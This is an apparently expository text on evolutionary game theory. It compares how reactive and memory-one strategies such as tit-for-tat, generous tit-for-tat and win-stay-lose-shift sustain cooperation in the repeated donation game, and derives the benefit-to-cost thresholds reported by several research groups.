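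Resisting ALLD is no longer enough to make a cooperative strategy stable. Tit-for-two-tats, (1, 1, 1, 0), defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. An ALLD player gets nothing from it in the long run, but a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting is never punished and earns 2b − c every two rounds, so tit-for-two-tats fails the middle condition at every ratio.

Glynatsi and colleagues proved that a reactive strategy need not be tested against every possible opponent, because the opponent always has a best reply that depends only on its own recent moves and involves no randomness. This leaves 16 opponents to check for two rounds of memory and at most 256 for three. In the donation game, two opponents are enough for two rounds and five for three. The five are ALLD, the alternating player and players who keep repeating CCD, CDD or CCDD.

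The conditions are simpler for players who only count defections. If the other player defected in k of the last n rounds, a partner can cooperate with probability at most

1 − (k/n)(c/b).

Each defection lowers the limit by c/(nb) and stays in memory for n rounds, so it provokes at least c/b further defections in total, the same minimum as with one round of memory. Longer memory lets players spread out their retaliation, but it does not reduce the total they need or lower the stability threshold, which is already one with a single round of memory.

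Glynatsi and colleagues found that with longer memory, partners become more common relative to defectors, the strategies that sustain mutual defection. With one round of memory, partners occupy a longer stretch of the square's edge than defectors only if b/c is above two. We can make the same comparison for two rounds, where defectors need p_DD = 0, p_CC ≤ c/b and an average of p_CD and p_DC no higher than c/(2b). The set of partners is larger than the set of defectors once b/c exceeds about 1.37, and seven times as large when b/c is 2.

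Simulations of evolution at b/c = 2 then began with a population of 100 ALLD players. They introduced ten million random mutants for strategies with one or two rounds of memory and twenty million for those with three. In each of the twenty runs for each type of strategy, the strategy that resisted the most mutants behaved like a partner. Across different values of b/c, memory and selection strength, cooperation was high only where partners were common. Cooperation rose with b/c, especially under strong selection. It also rose with memory, though much less among players who only counted.

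The equilibrium conditions limit only the average of p_CD and p_DC, but the successful players were usually less forgiving when the defection was more recent. Random mutants almost never have p_CC exactly equal to 1, so even cooperative residents occasionally defect without provocation. Glynatsi and colleagues found that these imperfect cooperators are harder to invade if they punish defection immediately.

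## Why does cooperation need a larger ratio to evolve among reactive strategies?

A strict enough GTFT strategy resists defectors at any benefit-to-cost ratio above one. But when reactive strategies compete for a long time and mutants are rare, generous strategies do best only if the benefit is about four times the cost. This is because GTFT can't keep out unconditional cooperators (ALLC), who earn as much as GTFT players do. Chance can therefore turn a GTFT population into an ALLC population, which defectors easily take over. WSLS needs a higher ratio than a strict GTFT to resist defectors, but it also keeps ALLC out, so it can do well in the long run at a lower ratio than GTFT can.

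### Four classes of strategies

Baek and colleagues put four classes of strategies through the same evolutionary process.

| | Deterministic | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| **Reactive** | 4 strategies | any p and q from 0 to 1 |
| **Memory-one** | 16 strategies | any four probabilities from 0 to 1 |

Each population had 100 players, who played endless games and made errors 1% of the time. Strategies spread by the Moran process, with a selection strength w of either 0.1 or 10. Baek and colleagues also worked out what happens as w approaches zero. Mutations were rare throughout.

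Baek and colleagues calculated exact results for the deterministic classes and approximated the stochastic ones with two methods that gave similar results. One method restricted probabilities to a grid, with steps of 0.02 for reactive strategies and 0.2 for memory-one strategies.

The other approach was to simulate a long series of random mutants, each of which replaces the residents with a probability equal to its fixation probability. Imhof and Nowak introduced this process in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Direct Reciprocity* (2010), and Baek and colleagues ran it for five million mutants in their simulations of reactive strategies. In this process, unlike in adaptive dynamics, a population of defectors can reach the cooperative edge of the square, because mutants can differ greatly from the residents and replace them by luck.

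### Defection among the four simplest strategies

A population that can use only the four deterministic reactive strategies cycles. TFT replaces ALLD, ALLC replaces TFT, and ALLD replaces ALLC. Sometimes the reverse of TFT comes between ALLC and ALLD, but leaving it out changes little.

The population spends most of its time at ALLD because that is the hardest strategy to displace. A lone TFT player among defectors earns no more than they do, so selection can't favor TFT until there are at least two TFT players. At the other two steps of the cycle, selection favors even a single mutant. In one example with w = 0.1, the population spent 61.9% of its time at ALLD. ALLD was the most common strategy at both selection strengths, whatever the cost of cooperation.

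When selection is very weak, a formula shows why a higher benefit does not help. All strategies are then almost equally common, and a strategy is slightly more common than average if it has a positive score. To calculate the score of strategy A, let π(A, B) be what an A player earns per round from a B player, and average

[π(A, A) − π(B, B)] + [π(A, B) − π(B, A)]

over every strategy B in the class. The first bracket is how much more two A players earn from each other than two B players do. The second is how much more an A player earns than a B player when they meet. Together they make the same comparison as a half-and-half contest between A and B.

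Random strategies cooperate half the time on average, both among themselves and with ALLD. Two ALLD players earn (b − c)/2 less from each other than two players of a random strategy do. When an ALLD player meets a random opponent, it earns b/2 and the opponent loses c/2, a difference of (b + c)/2. The score of ALLD is the second difference minus the first, which is always c because raising b increases both by the same amount. For example, with c = 1, the score is 2 − 1 = 1 at b = 3 and 5.5 − 4.5 = 1 at b = 10.

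The table gives the scores of five strategies when errors are very rare. The GTFT row applies to stochastic reactive strategies, and the WSLS row applies to deterministic memory-one strategies.

| Strategy | Gain with its own kind | Gain over random opponents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | −(b − c)/2 | (b + c)/2 | c |
| ALLC | (b − c)/2 | −(b + c)/2 | −c |
| TFT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GTFT with q close to 0 | (b − c)/2 | about 0 | about (b − c)/2 |
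| WSLS | (b − c)/2 | 31(b + c)/240 | (151b − 89c)/240 |

TFT scores zero because it cooperates as often as its opponent does, and because errors make two TFT players cooperate only half the time. Of the four deterministic reactive strategies, only ALLD has a positive score, whatever the ratio.

### What forgiveness adds

GTFT, a stochastic reactive strategy, lets players recover from errors. Under strong selection, when b/c was 5, the strategies that lasted longest formed two clusters, one around ALLD and one of generous strategies that always responded to cooperation with cooperation. When b/c was 1.67, the generous cluster was smaller and the population mostly used defecting strategies.

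Under weak selection, Baek and colleagues searched for the strategy with the highest score at each cost. They found three ranges.

| b/c | Most favoured stochastic reactive strategy |
|---|---|
| Above 4 | A generous strategy like GTFT |
| 2.5 to 4 | Never return cooperation, and occasionally cooperate after a defection |
| Below 2.5 | ALLD |

The figure of four depends partly on the error rate. If errors were vanishingly rare, a GTFT strategy that hardly ever forgave would score (b − c)/2, more than ALLD scores when b/c is above three. With a 1% error rate, players using this strategy would cooperate with one another only slightly more than half the time. To cooperate about 92% of the time, they would have to forgive one defection in ten, and random opponents would then outscore them.

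The strategy in the middle range has the form (0, q), where q is small. It always defects after its opponent cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after its opponent defects. It does well because it cooperates more often with its own kind than with random opponents. Two of these players defect against each other in nearly every round, so each cooperates with a probability of almost q. A random opponent defects only about half the time, so it receives cooperation only about half as often.

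Compared with ALLD, a small q raises what two players earn from each other by (b − c)q and lowers their gain over random opponents by 5(b + c)q/12. It therefore raises the score if b/c is above 17/7, or about 2.43, which is close to the 2.5 that Baek and colleagues found when players make errors. Even at a ratio of 4, the best q is only about 0.2, and two such players cooperate in a sixth of rounds, so players in the middle range still mostly defect.

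### Why WSLS overtakes defection sooner

Among the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, WSLS scores higher than ALLD when 151b − 89c > 240c, which means b/c must be above 329/151, or about 2.18. When errors are very rare, very strict GTFT players do as well against each other as WSLS players do against each other. But WSLS players also earn more than random opponents do, mostly because they exploit opponents who keep cooperating with them. GTFT players do not exploit anyone, so they need a higher ratio to overtake ALLD.

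At w = 0.1, the population also shifts from WSLS to ALLD as the cost of cooperation rises. In one example with a low cost, the population spent 26.0% of its time with WSLS and 10.9% with ALLD. No mutant had an advantage in a WSLS population, while ALLD could be invaded by TFT, WSLS and (0, 0, 1, 0), which cooperates only after it has exploited the other player. In another example, the cost was above half the benefit, so WSLS no longer resisted invasion. Its share fell to 7.8%, and ALLD's rose to 26.6%. The difference is larger under strong selection, where WSLS can account for almost all of the time when the cost is low.

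Among stochastic memory-one strategies, weak selection most favours a variant of WSLS when b/c is above about 2.2. This threshold is nearly the same as for deterministic strategies, so randomness hardly changes the ratio WSLS needs. Randomness matters much more to reactive strategies, because without it they cannot be generous and still retaliate.

At ratios just below 2.2, the most favoured strategy is (0, 1, 0, 0), which cooperates only if the player cooperated in the last round and the other player defected. At still lower ratios, ALLD is the most favoured. Two players who use (0, 1, 0, 0) usually defect, but if one cooperates by mistake, that player keeps cooperating and the other keeps defecting until the next error. On average, each player cooperates in a quarter of rounds and earns (b − c)/4.

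An ALLD player would earn b/3 in this population, so the strategy is easy to invade in principle. But a random mutant is almost never exactly ALLD. Nearly all mutants cooperate with some probability after every outcome, and as soon as both players cooperate in the same round, the (0, 1, 0, 0) player goes back to defecting. Such mutants therefore earn what they would earn in a population of defectors. Baek and colleagues conclude that how long a strategy lasts depends both on whether some mutant could beat it and on how likely that mutant is to appear.

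They then compared how often players cooperated in each class under strong selection.

- Players who could not respond to earlier moves at all evolved to defect.
- Among reactive strategies, stochastic ones led to more cooperation when its cost was low. When the cost was high, deterministic ones did slightly better. A third of the mutants that appear among deterministic ALLD players use TFT, while random stochastic mutants are rarely close to it.
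- Memory-one strategies generally led to more cooperation than reactive ones. When the cost was low, the deterministic strategies did best.

Stochastic memory-one players cooperated less for two reasons. Mutants that differ slightly from WSLS are at a slight disadvantage, so they sometimes replace it by chance, and some are easier for ALLD to invade. Many long-lasting residents also only approximated WSLS and took longer to return to cooperation after an error.

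### From GTFT to ALLC to ALLD

The cycle among stochastic reactive strategies resembles the one among the four deterministic strategies, except that GTFT makes the cooperative part last longer.

1. A fairly strict reciprocator, such as TFT or a GTFT player with a small q, takes over from defectors, and more generous strategies follow.
2. Once the defectors are gone, GTFT players have nobody to retaliate against. In a game without errors, they cooperate in every round, just as ALLC players do, and everyone earns b − c.
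3. The number of ALLC players, or of GTFT players who forgive too much, rises and falls by chance. In a population of 100, a single ALLC mutant takes over with a probability of 1%.
4. Selection then favours an ALLD mutant from the start, and the population returns to ALLD.

Errors do not protect GTFT players from the third step, but they do protect WSLS players, who exploit ALLC players.

A lower benefit-to-cost ratio makes cooperation harder to establish and easier to lose. Suppose a GTFT player forgives one defection in ten. At a ratio of 5, GTFT earns more than ALLD once it makes up 3% of the population, but at a ratio of 1.5 it has to make up 22%. GTFT also can't forgive as often and still resist ALLD when the ratio is lower. If q, the probability of forgiving a defection, drifted at random between 0 and 1, GTFT players would be too forgiving to resist ALLD a fifth of the time at a ratio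 of 5 and two thirds of the time at a ratio of 1.5.

Imhof and Nowak tested the role of particular strategies with knock-out experiments. They found that TFT only weakly helps cooperation emerge, while ALLC strongly helps defection emerge. Cooperation among reactive players therefore depends less on having TFT to start it than on avoiding ALLC once it has started.

### Two limit theorems

Tkadlec and colleagues proved two results that separate the contest between GTFT and ALLD from the effect of ALLC. Both results assume rare mutations, a game without errors, a population that becomes very large, and a single GTFT strategy with a fixed forgiveness q between 0 and 1.

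In the first, players can use only ALLD or GTFT. A GTFT player earns b − c from another GTFT player and −qc from a defector. A defector earns qb from a GTFT player and nothing from another defector. If a share x of the population plays GTFT, it does better than ALLD when

x(b − c) − (1 − x)qc > xqb,

which simplifies to

x > qc/((1 − q)(b − c)).

Either strategy can replace the other only by crossing this barrier against selection, provided that GTFT is strict enough to resist ALLD. The chance of crossing it shrinks exponentially as the population grows, and it shrinks faster for the strategy that has further to go. In a large population, one direction therefore becomes vastly more likely than the other. GTFT prevails if the barrier is below one half, which requires

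q < (b − c)/(b + c).

If q is above this limit, ALLD prevails. The limit is stricter than the one for resisting rare defectors, 1 − c/b, as the table shows.

| b/c | GTFT resists rare defectors if q is below | GTFT prevails over ALLD if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

If a player forgives a defection with probability q, the ratio must be above (1 + q)/(1 − q). A player who forgives one defection in ten needs a ratio of only 1.22, and the requirement approaches one as q approaches zero. The contest with ALLD therefore can't by itself explain why reactive strategies need such a high ratio.

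The second theorem adds ALLC. Defection then prevails in large populations at every ratio, however strict GTFT is. The population still has to cross a barrier to leave ALLD, and the chance of this falls exponentially with population size N. But it can leave GTFT by drifting to ALLC, with a probability of 1/N for each mutant, which falls much more slowly. Selection then helps ALLD replace ALLC.

The following calculation shows how quickly this takes effect. It uses Tkadlec and colleagues' imitation process with β = 10, b = 1 and c = 0.5, so the ratio b/c is 2. GTFT players forgive one defection in ten, and mutants are equally likely to use either of the other two strategies.

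| Population size | Chance that a GTFT mutant replaces ALLD | Chance that an ALLC mutant replaces GTFT | Share of time spent with ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.38% | 1.0% | 72% |
| 200 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 97% |

Without ALLC, all three populations would spend nearly all their time with GTFT, because a defector has practically no chance of replacing GTFT directly. A higher b/c only delays the change until the population is larger. At b/c = 5, the barrier is so much lower that the population must be about ten times as large for the same exponential decline.

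Tkadlec and colleagues ran a similar comparison in which they replaced ALLC with a second copy of ALLD. This made mutants twice as likely to be defectors, yet cooperation was high at all sufficiently low mutation rates. The extra defectors therefore reduced cooperation less than unconditional cooperators did.

The second theorem doesn't rule out long periods of cooperation among reactive players, because real populations are finite and the theorem fixes q above zero. When players can use any reactive strategy, some mutants have a q very close to zero and lose almost nothing to defectors. These mutants probably make it easier for a population to leave ALLD than the theorem implies, which would help explain why a high ratio can be enough for cooperation in simulations.

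Pal, Lambert and Nowak (2025), in *Stabilizing unconditional cooperation*, looked for a way to block the last step, from ALLC to ALLD. In their model, once the number of defectors passes a threshold, some offspring of ALLC players switch to a rescue strategy. If the rescue strategy drives the defectors out, the population may return to ALLC. A GTFT population that has drifted to ALLC has no such switch. In the rare-mutation limit, a new retaliator would appear only after the defectors had taken over or died out.

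### The most favoured strategy and the amount of cooperation

Under weak selection, a cooperative strategy becomes the most favoured one at a ratio of 4 for reactive strategies and about 2.2 for memory-one strategies. The most favoured strategy is the one that gains most from a small amount of selection. These ratios do not mark where players start to cooperate more than half the time. As selection approaches zero, all strategies become equally common, so stochastic reactive players cooperate about half the time at any ratio.

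Even with stronger selection, the most common strategy may be present less than half the time. At w = 0.1, WSLS was the most common strategy with a share of 26.0%, so the population's cooperation rate depended mainly on the other fifteen strategies. A population could cooperate more than half the time even if ALLD were its most common strategy, or less than half the time even if a generous strategy were.

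The two criteria can also give almost the same threshold. For a simplified version of the Imhof–Nowak process, with random replacement in one case out of 10,000, LaPorte and Nowak calculated that GTFT is the most successful reactive strategy when b/c is above 4.46, and that players cooperate more than half the time when b/c is above 4.44. But the cooperation rate can also rise slowly with b/c instead of jumping at a particular ratio, as it did when Tkadlec and colleagues simulated reactive strategies with rare mutations and β = 10.

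## Can the larger bound be calculated exactly?

Exact thresholds exist for simplified versions of the evolutionary process. Among reactive strategies with p above q, players cooperate more than half the time if b/c is above 2 + √2 (about 3.41). Allowing every reactive strategy raises the threshold to about 4.4. For very weak selection in a large, well-mixed population, a different calculation gives thresholds of 5 for deterministic reactive strategies and 2.21 for deterministic memory-one strategies, if nobody makes errors.

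### Lines from the TFT corner

LaPorte and Nowak simplified the Imhof–Nowak process by replacing its fixation probabilities with a fixed rule. With a small probability μ, called the noise level, a random mutant takes over regardless of its payoff. Otherwise, it takes over if it earns more against the residents than they earn against each other, and dies out if it doesn't.

Suppose the residents use (p, q), with r = p − q. They cooperate with each other in a share s of rounds, and a mutant cooperates with them in a share x. By the payoff formula for reactive strategies, the mutant earns more than the residents if r > c/b, as it is in the cooperative region, and x > s, or if r < c/b and x < s.

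We still need to know when the mutant cooperates more. If r′ and s′ are the mutant's own values of r and s, the equations for long-run cooperation rates give

x − s = (s′ − s)(1 − r′)/(1 − rr′).

The factor multiplying s′ − s is positive, so the mutant cooperates more with the residents than they do with each other exactly when two mutants would cooperate more than two residents. The condition for a takeover becomes

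(r − c/b)(s′ − s) > 0.

Strategies with the same s lie on a straight line through the TFT corner of the square, so we can apply this rule by drawing the line from that corner through the resident strategy. Every mutant above the line takes over if the resident is inside the cooperative region, and every mutant below the line takes over if the resident is outside it.

For example, two players who use (0.8, 0.2) cooperate half the time, and their line is the diagonal from the TFT corner to the opposite corner. Their r is 0.6. If b/c = 3, then c/b is 1/3, which is less than r, so any mutant above the diagonal replaces them. If b/c = 1.5, then c/b is 2/3, which is greater than r, so any mutant below the diagonal replaces them.

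### Why the region must fill half the space

LaPorte and Nowak first allowed only strategies with p above q, which fill the lower right half of the square. The cooperative region takes up a share z = (1 − c/b)² of that half. They proved that players cooperate more than half the time exactly when z is above one half, whatever the noise level. This requires c/b to be below 1 − 1/√2, or

b/c > 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41.

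One half is the critical share because of a symmetry. Strategies with the same r lie on a line parallel to the diagonal from ALLD to ALLC, and s rises linearly along it from 0 at the bottom edge to 1 at the right-hand edge. A random mutant's s is therefore equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whether or not the mutant is in the cooperative region.

- A resident inside the region loses only to mutants that cooperate more, so the next mutant replaces it with probability 1 − s.
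- A resident outside the region loses only to mutants that cooperate less, so the next mutant replaces it with probability s.

If we swap cooperation with defection and the inside of the region with the outside, the process stays the same except that z becomes 1 − z. When z is one half, the swap changes nothing, so neither cooperation nor defection can have an advantage.

Suppose b/c is 4 and the residents use (0.9, 0.3), which is inside the region. They cooperate 75% of the time, and one mutant in four can replace them. If that mutant is (0.98, 0.38), the population stays inside the region and cooperates 95% of the time, so only one mutant in 20 can replace it. But if the mutant is (0.95, 0.9), the population cooperates almost as much but barely rewards cooperation, which puts it outside the region. About 95% of mutants can then replace it, all of them less cooperative.

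A population leaves defection by the opposite route. Players who use (0.2, 0.02) cooperate with each other in about 2% of rounds. A mutant who uses (0.9, 0.001) takes over because it cooperates even less with copies of itself. But because it reliably returns cooperation, nearly any mutant that cooperates more can then replace it.

The next table works out the average cooperation rate from LaPorte and Nowak's formula, for a ratio on each side of the bound.

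| b/c | Share of the space in the cooperative region | Noise of 1 in 100 | Noise of 1 in 10,000 | Noise of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% | 38% | 27% | 11% |
| 3.41 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 56% | 63% | 76% | 91% |

Noise makes the change more gradual but does not move the bound. As the noise vanishes, the cooperation rate approaches 0 below the bound and 1 above it. The approach is slow because the ratio of the time the population spends inside the region to the time it spends outside is close to (1/μ)^(2z − 1). At b/c = 4, the exponent is only 0.125, so making the noise 10,000 times rarer raises this ratio from about three to about ten.

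The bound also holds under a more demanding rule for takeovers. Some mutants earn more against the residents than the residents do, but less against their own kind than the residents earn against them, so the two strategies could coexist. In the donation game, these are the mutants across the region's boundary from the residents. In an extended process, LaPorte and Nowak let such mutants take over only with a fixed probability w. This makes the region harder to enter and harder to leave to the same degree, so for strategies with p above q, cooperation still needs a ratio above 2 + √2.

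The result also holds for players who choose how much to help instead of either helping fully or refusing. If each player's level of help is a linear function of the other's last level, ranging from q after no help to p after full help, the payoffs and the bound are the same as for reactive strategies.

### Adding the other half of the square

The other half of the square contains strategies that cooperate more often after the other player defects than after the other player cooperates. When LaPorte and Nowak included them, at a noise level of 1 in 10,000, players cooperated more than half the time only if b/c was above about 4.4 (c/b below 0.225). At that threshold, the region takes up about 30% of the whole square, compared with 25% at a b/c of 3.41.

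The added strategies are always outside the cooperative region. Whenever one of them takes over, only mutants that cooperate less can replace it. A ratio of 4 is therefore high enough for cooperation to prevail among strategies with p above q, but not among all reactive strategies.

However, the effect is limited because two players who use the same one of these strategies cooperate nearly always or nearly never only if the strategy is close to ALLC or ALLD. For example, two players who use (0.5, 1) cooperate in two thirds of rounds. Inside the region, such a mutant can't replace residents who cooperate 95% of the time. The added strategies matter mainly while the population is moving between cooperation and defection.

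Unlike the bound of 3.41, the figure of 4.4 depends on the noise level. When random replacement is rarer, the population spends more time close to full cooperation or full defection, where few of the added strategies can invade. The same calculation gives about 3.8 at a noise level of 1 in 100 million, and the threshold approaches 3.41 as the noise goes to zero.

### Weak selection on a network

In LaPorte and Nowak's process, a mutant with the slightest advantage is certain to take over. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) covers the opposite extreme, in which payoffs hardly affect who copies whom. The players occupy the nodes of a network and play the repeated game with their neighbours. Occasionally, a random player copies a neighbour, with a slight preference for neighbours with higher payoffs. Mutants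 are again rare.

Under these assumptions, the b/c at which players cooperate half the time is

(Lτ + 1)/(τ + L),

where τ depends only on the network and L only on the class of strategies, the length of the game and the error rate.

The network coefficient τ is the critical b/c when neighbours play only one round. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, showed how to calculate it for any network by tracing each strategy back through the players it was copied from. Players two steps apart compete, because the neighbour between them may copy either one. Cooperation can succeed if a cooperator's neighbours are more likely to be cooperators than its competitors' neighbours are. In a large network where everyone has k equally strong ties, τ is about k. It is closer to 1 when each player has one especially strong tie.

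Some networks, including a well-mixed population, have a negative τ, which means that no benefit is large enough for cooperation to succeed in a single round. Suppose a player in a well-mixed population pays c to give b to one of the other N − 1 players. The others gain b/(N − 1) each on average, so the cooperator falls behind them by c + b/(N − 1), and a larger benefit widens the gap. The player could get ahead only by paying to harm another player by more than N − 1 times the cost. So τ is −(N − 1), which agrees with the value of −2 that Allen and colleagues give for three players who are all connected.

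Repetition can make cooperation possible even where τ is negative. For endless games without errors, Sun and colleagues found that L is 5 for deterministic reactive strategies and 529/239, or about 2.21, for deterministic memory-one strategies. In a well-mixed population of 100, τ is −99, and the two thresholds are

(5 × (−99) + 1)/(−99 + 5) = 494/94 ≈ 5.26

and, by the same formula with L = 529/239, about 2.25. The table applies the formula to other populations.

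| Population | τ | One round | Deterministic reactive | Deterministic memory-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, 4 neighbours each | 4 | 4 | 2.33 | 1.59 |
| Large network, 10 neighbours each | 10 | 10 | 3.40 | 1.89 |
| Well-mixed, 100 players | −99 | no ratio | 5.26 | 2.25 |
| Well-mixed, 20 players | −19 | no ratio | 6.71 | 2.45 |
| Well-mixed, 5 players | −4 | no ratio | no ratio | 4.40 |

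If τ and L are both above 1, the threshold is lower than either, so a sparse network and repeated play together lower it more than each does alone. If τ is negative, cooperation requires τ < −L. A well-mixed population meets this condition only if it has at least seven players when they use deterministic reactive strategies, or at least four when they use memory-one strategies. As such a population grows, the threshold approaches L.

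### What L measures

We can find L by comparing what cooperative strategies gain among themselves with what they lose to others. For two strategies A and B, let s_A and s_B be their cooperation rates with their own kind, and x_A and x_B their cooperation rates with each other.

- Two A players each earn (b − c)(s_A − s_B) more than two B players do.
- When an A player meets a B player, the A player earns (b + c)(x_A − x_B) less.

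These are the two brackets in the weak-selection score from the previous section. To see whether selection raises cooperation overall, we multiply each difference by s_A − s_B, so that gains by the more cooperative strategy count in favour of cooperation, and average over all pairs. Let V be the average of (s_A − s_B)² and W the average of (s_A − s_B)(x_A − x_B). In a large, well-mixed population, players cooperate more than half the time if

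(b − c)V > (b + c)W.

When V is greater than W, b/c must therefore be above L = (V + W)/(V − W). On other networks, players meet their own kind either more or less often, which multiplies the left-hand side by (τ + 1)/(τ − 1). Rearranging gives Sun and colleagues' formula.

Without errors, the first move can affect the whole game, so there are eight deterministic reactive strategies: ALLD, ALLC, TFT and the reverse of TFT, each with either opening move. Two ALLC players cooperate all the time, as do two TFT players who open with cooperation. Two ALLD players never cooperate, and neither do two TFT players who open with defection. Two players of the reverse strategy with the same opening move cooperate half the time. Averaging over all pairs gives V = 3/8 and W = 1/4, so

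L = (3/8 + 1/4)/(3/8 − 1/4) = 5.

The figure of 5 depends on TFT players never making a mistake. With errors, two TFT players cooperate half the time, whatever their opening move. When errors are very rare, V falls to 1/4, the same as W, and the condition becomes b − c > b + c, which is impossible. V and W remain equal at higher error rates, so L is infinite. The threshold is then τ, as in a game with one round, and no ratio b/c is enough in a well-mixed population.

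### Errors, short games and longer memory

Sun and colleagues found that for deterministic memory-one strategies, their L stays positive when errors are rare but becomes negative when errors are frequent. A negative L means that W exceeds V, so cooperative strategies lose more to others than they gain among themselves. When L is negative, repeated play makes cooperation harder in networks where it could succeed in a single round. For stochastic strategies, both reactive and memory-one, L rises steadily with the error rate.

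Shorter games also usually raise L, except for deterministic reactive strategies without errors, for which L is lowest at a continuation probability of about 0.9.

Memory-one strategies need a lower ratio than reactive ones when games are long and errors are rare, but reactive strategies do better when games are short or errors are common. This holds for both deterministic and stochastic strategies. So remembering one's own last move, which WSLS requires, is not always an advantage.

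In endless games without errors, L also falls as players remember more rounds. At each memory length, L is lower when they remember both players' moves than when they remember only the other player's. In games that are likely to end soon, a shorter memory works better. These results cover every strategy with a given memory length, not only well-designed ones such as all-or-none, which suggests that longer memory can help a population even if nobody has chosen the best strategies in advance.

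Sun and colleagues also report that deterministic strategies generally support cooperation better than stochastic ones, which they see as a challenge to the usual case for GTFT. For reactive strategies with one round of memory, this cannot be true once players make errors, because the deterministic value of L is then infinite. Even without errors, the comparison is weak evidence about GTFT. When selection is very weak, all strategies are almost equally common, so L depends on the whole class. Most random stochastic strategies respond only weakly to the other player's last move, and GTFT makes up a tiny part of the square. GTFT becomes common only when selection is strong enough to favour it over the rest.

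### Why 3.41, 4.4 and 5 can all be right

Each of the three figures is the ratio at which players cooperate half the time, but they come from different sets of strategies and different rules for takeovers. We can separate the effects of these two differences by calculating L for the strategies that LaPorte and Nowak studied. For a large, well-mixed population without errors, L is about 2.83 for strategies with p above q and about 9.0 for the whole square.

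| Strategies | Threshold if any advantage wins | Threshold under very weak selection |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive, p above q | 3.41 | 2.83 |
| All stochastic reactive | 4.4 | 9.0 |
| Deterministic reactive, no errors | | 5 |
| Deterministic reactive, with errors | | no ratio |
| Deterministic memory-one, no errors | | 2.21 |

The first column assumes a noise level of 1 in 10,000, which affects only the figure of 4.4.

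Neither selection rule consistently favors cooperation more than the other. Among strategies with p above q, cooperation needs a lower benefit-to-cost ratio under weak selection. One reason is that the weak-selection calculation includes the payoffs mutants get from each other, which helps cooperative mutants. LaPorte and Nowak's basic rule depends only on how a single mutant does against the residents.

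Adding the other half of the square reverses the order of the two thresholds. Under weak selection, the population uses every strategy about equally often, so the added strategies account for half of its time and raise the threshold from 2.83 to 9.0. If any advantage is enough to win, the population spends most of its time close to full cooperation or full defection. The added strategies then have much less influence, and the threshold rises only from 3.41 to 4.4.

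The cooperation rate also changes by a different amount when b/c crosses each threshold. Under very weak selection, it moves from just below one half to just above it. In LaPorte and Nowak's process, with p above q and a noise level of 1 in 10,000, the rate rises from 27% at b/c = 3 to 76% at b/c = 4.

The exact results also agree with the simulations. The players that Baek and colleagues studied made errors 1% of the time, so an infinite L fits their finding that ALLD was the most common deterministic reactive strategy at every cost. Their threshold of 4 for stochastic reactive strategies is where a generous strategy becomes the most favoured one, whereas 9.0 is the threshold for players to cooperate half the time under weak selection.

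All these calculations assume that the population has settled on a single strategy before the next mutant appears. Nowak simulated large populations with frequent mutation, and they cooperated at ratios far below any threshold in the table.

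## Do the bounds survive frequent mutation?

Frequent mutation doesn't change the stability thresholds, because they come from payoff comparisons that don't involve the mutation rate. WSLS, for example, still needs a benefit-to-cost ratio above two to resist a rare defector. But the evolutionary thresholds, which range from 2.2 to 5 in the limit of rare mutation, no longer hold. When players often try new strategies, cooperation can prevail at ratios close to one.

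### Cooperation at ratios below two

Tkadlec and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players in endless games, with a selection strength of β = 10. In each generation, every player adopts a random new strategy with probability u, the mutation rate, and otherwise may imitate a role model as before. At a mutation rate of 1%, one player mutates per generation on average, so several strategies are usually present at once.

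Reactive and memory-one players cooperated little at b/c ratios below two when mutations were rare, but cooperation became common at ratios well below two when mutations were frequent. Mutation rates of 1% to 3% worked best for reactive strategies and 3% to 5% for memory-one strategies, though the optimum depended on b/c.

Strategies with two rounds of memory gave a similar result. There are too many stochastic ones to explore thoroughly, so Tkadlec and colleagues used the 65,536 deterministic ones, with an error rate of 0.1%. When b/c was high, players cooperated at both low and intermediate mutation rates. When b/c was very close to one, they hardly cooperated at either. At values of b/c in between, they cooperated only at intermediate mutation rates.

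More mutation is not always better. As mutation becomes rarer, cooperation falls, rises and falls again:

- At u = 100%, every player picks a new strategy at random in each generation. Reactive players then cooperate exactly half the time, whatever the ratio.
- As u decreases, selection begins to matter and cooperation drops towards zero.
- At a mutation rate of around 10%, cooperation jumps to a high level, and it peaks at around 1%.
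- As mutations become rarer still, cooperation declines again, and it is close to zero at around 0.01%.

Tkadlec and colleagues call the low stretch the valley and the high one the hump. They found both for most of the ratios and population sizes they tried, although the positions shifted.

At b/c = 2, most players were close to the defecting edge of the square of reactive strategies when the mutation rate was 0.01%, and close to the GTFT edge when it was 1%. Frequent mutation therefore made populations spend more time with strategies that were already stable, rather than creating a new way to cooperate.

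### Was the older threshold two, or higher?

Tkadlec and colleagues describe the earlier results in two ways. In their abstract, they put the threshold at two for players who remember one round, and in their discussion they give the same figure for players who respond to the other's last move. In their introduction, however, they cite Baek and colleagues for the claim that reactive strategies need a larger ratio than the two that WSLS needs.

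The evidence for a threshold benefit-to-cost ratio of two comes mainly from memory-one strategies. WSLS resists defectors only above that ratio, and Baek and colleagues found that a variant of WSLS becomes the most favoured strategy at about 2.2. The thresholds for reactive strategies are higher. Baek and colleagues found 4, and LaPorte and Nowak found 3.41 or about 4.4, depending on which reactive strategies they allowed.

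When mutations are rare, cooperation among reactive players becomes noticeable at a benefit-to-cost ratio of roughly two and rises only slowly above it. A ratio of two is therefore not enough for cooperation to prevail among them, and frequent mutation lowers the requirement by more than the abstract suggests.

### Three strategies at a ratio of 1.43

To explain the valley and the hump, Tkadlec and colleagues limited the strategies to ALLD, ALLC and a GTFT that forgives one defection in ten. They set b = 1 and c = 0.7, so b/c is about 1.43. The table shows what each strategy earns per round.

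| | Against ALLD | Against GTFT | Against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLD earns** | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| **GTFT earns** | −0.07 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **ALLC earns** | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

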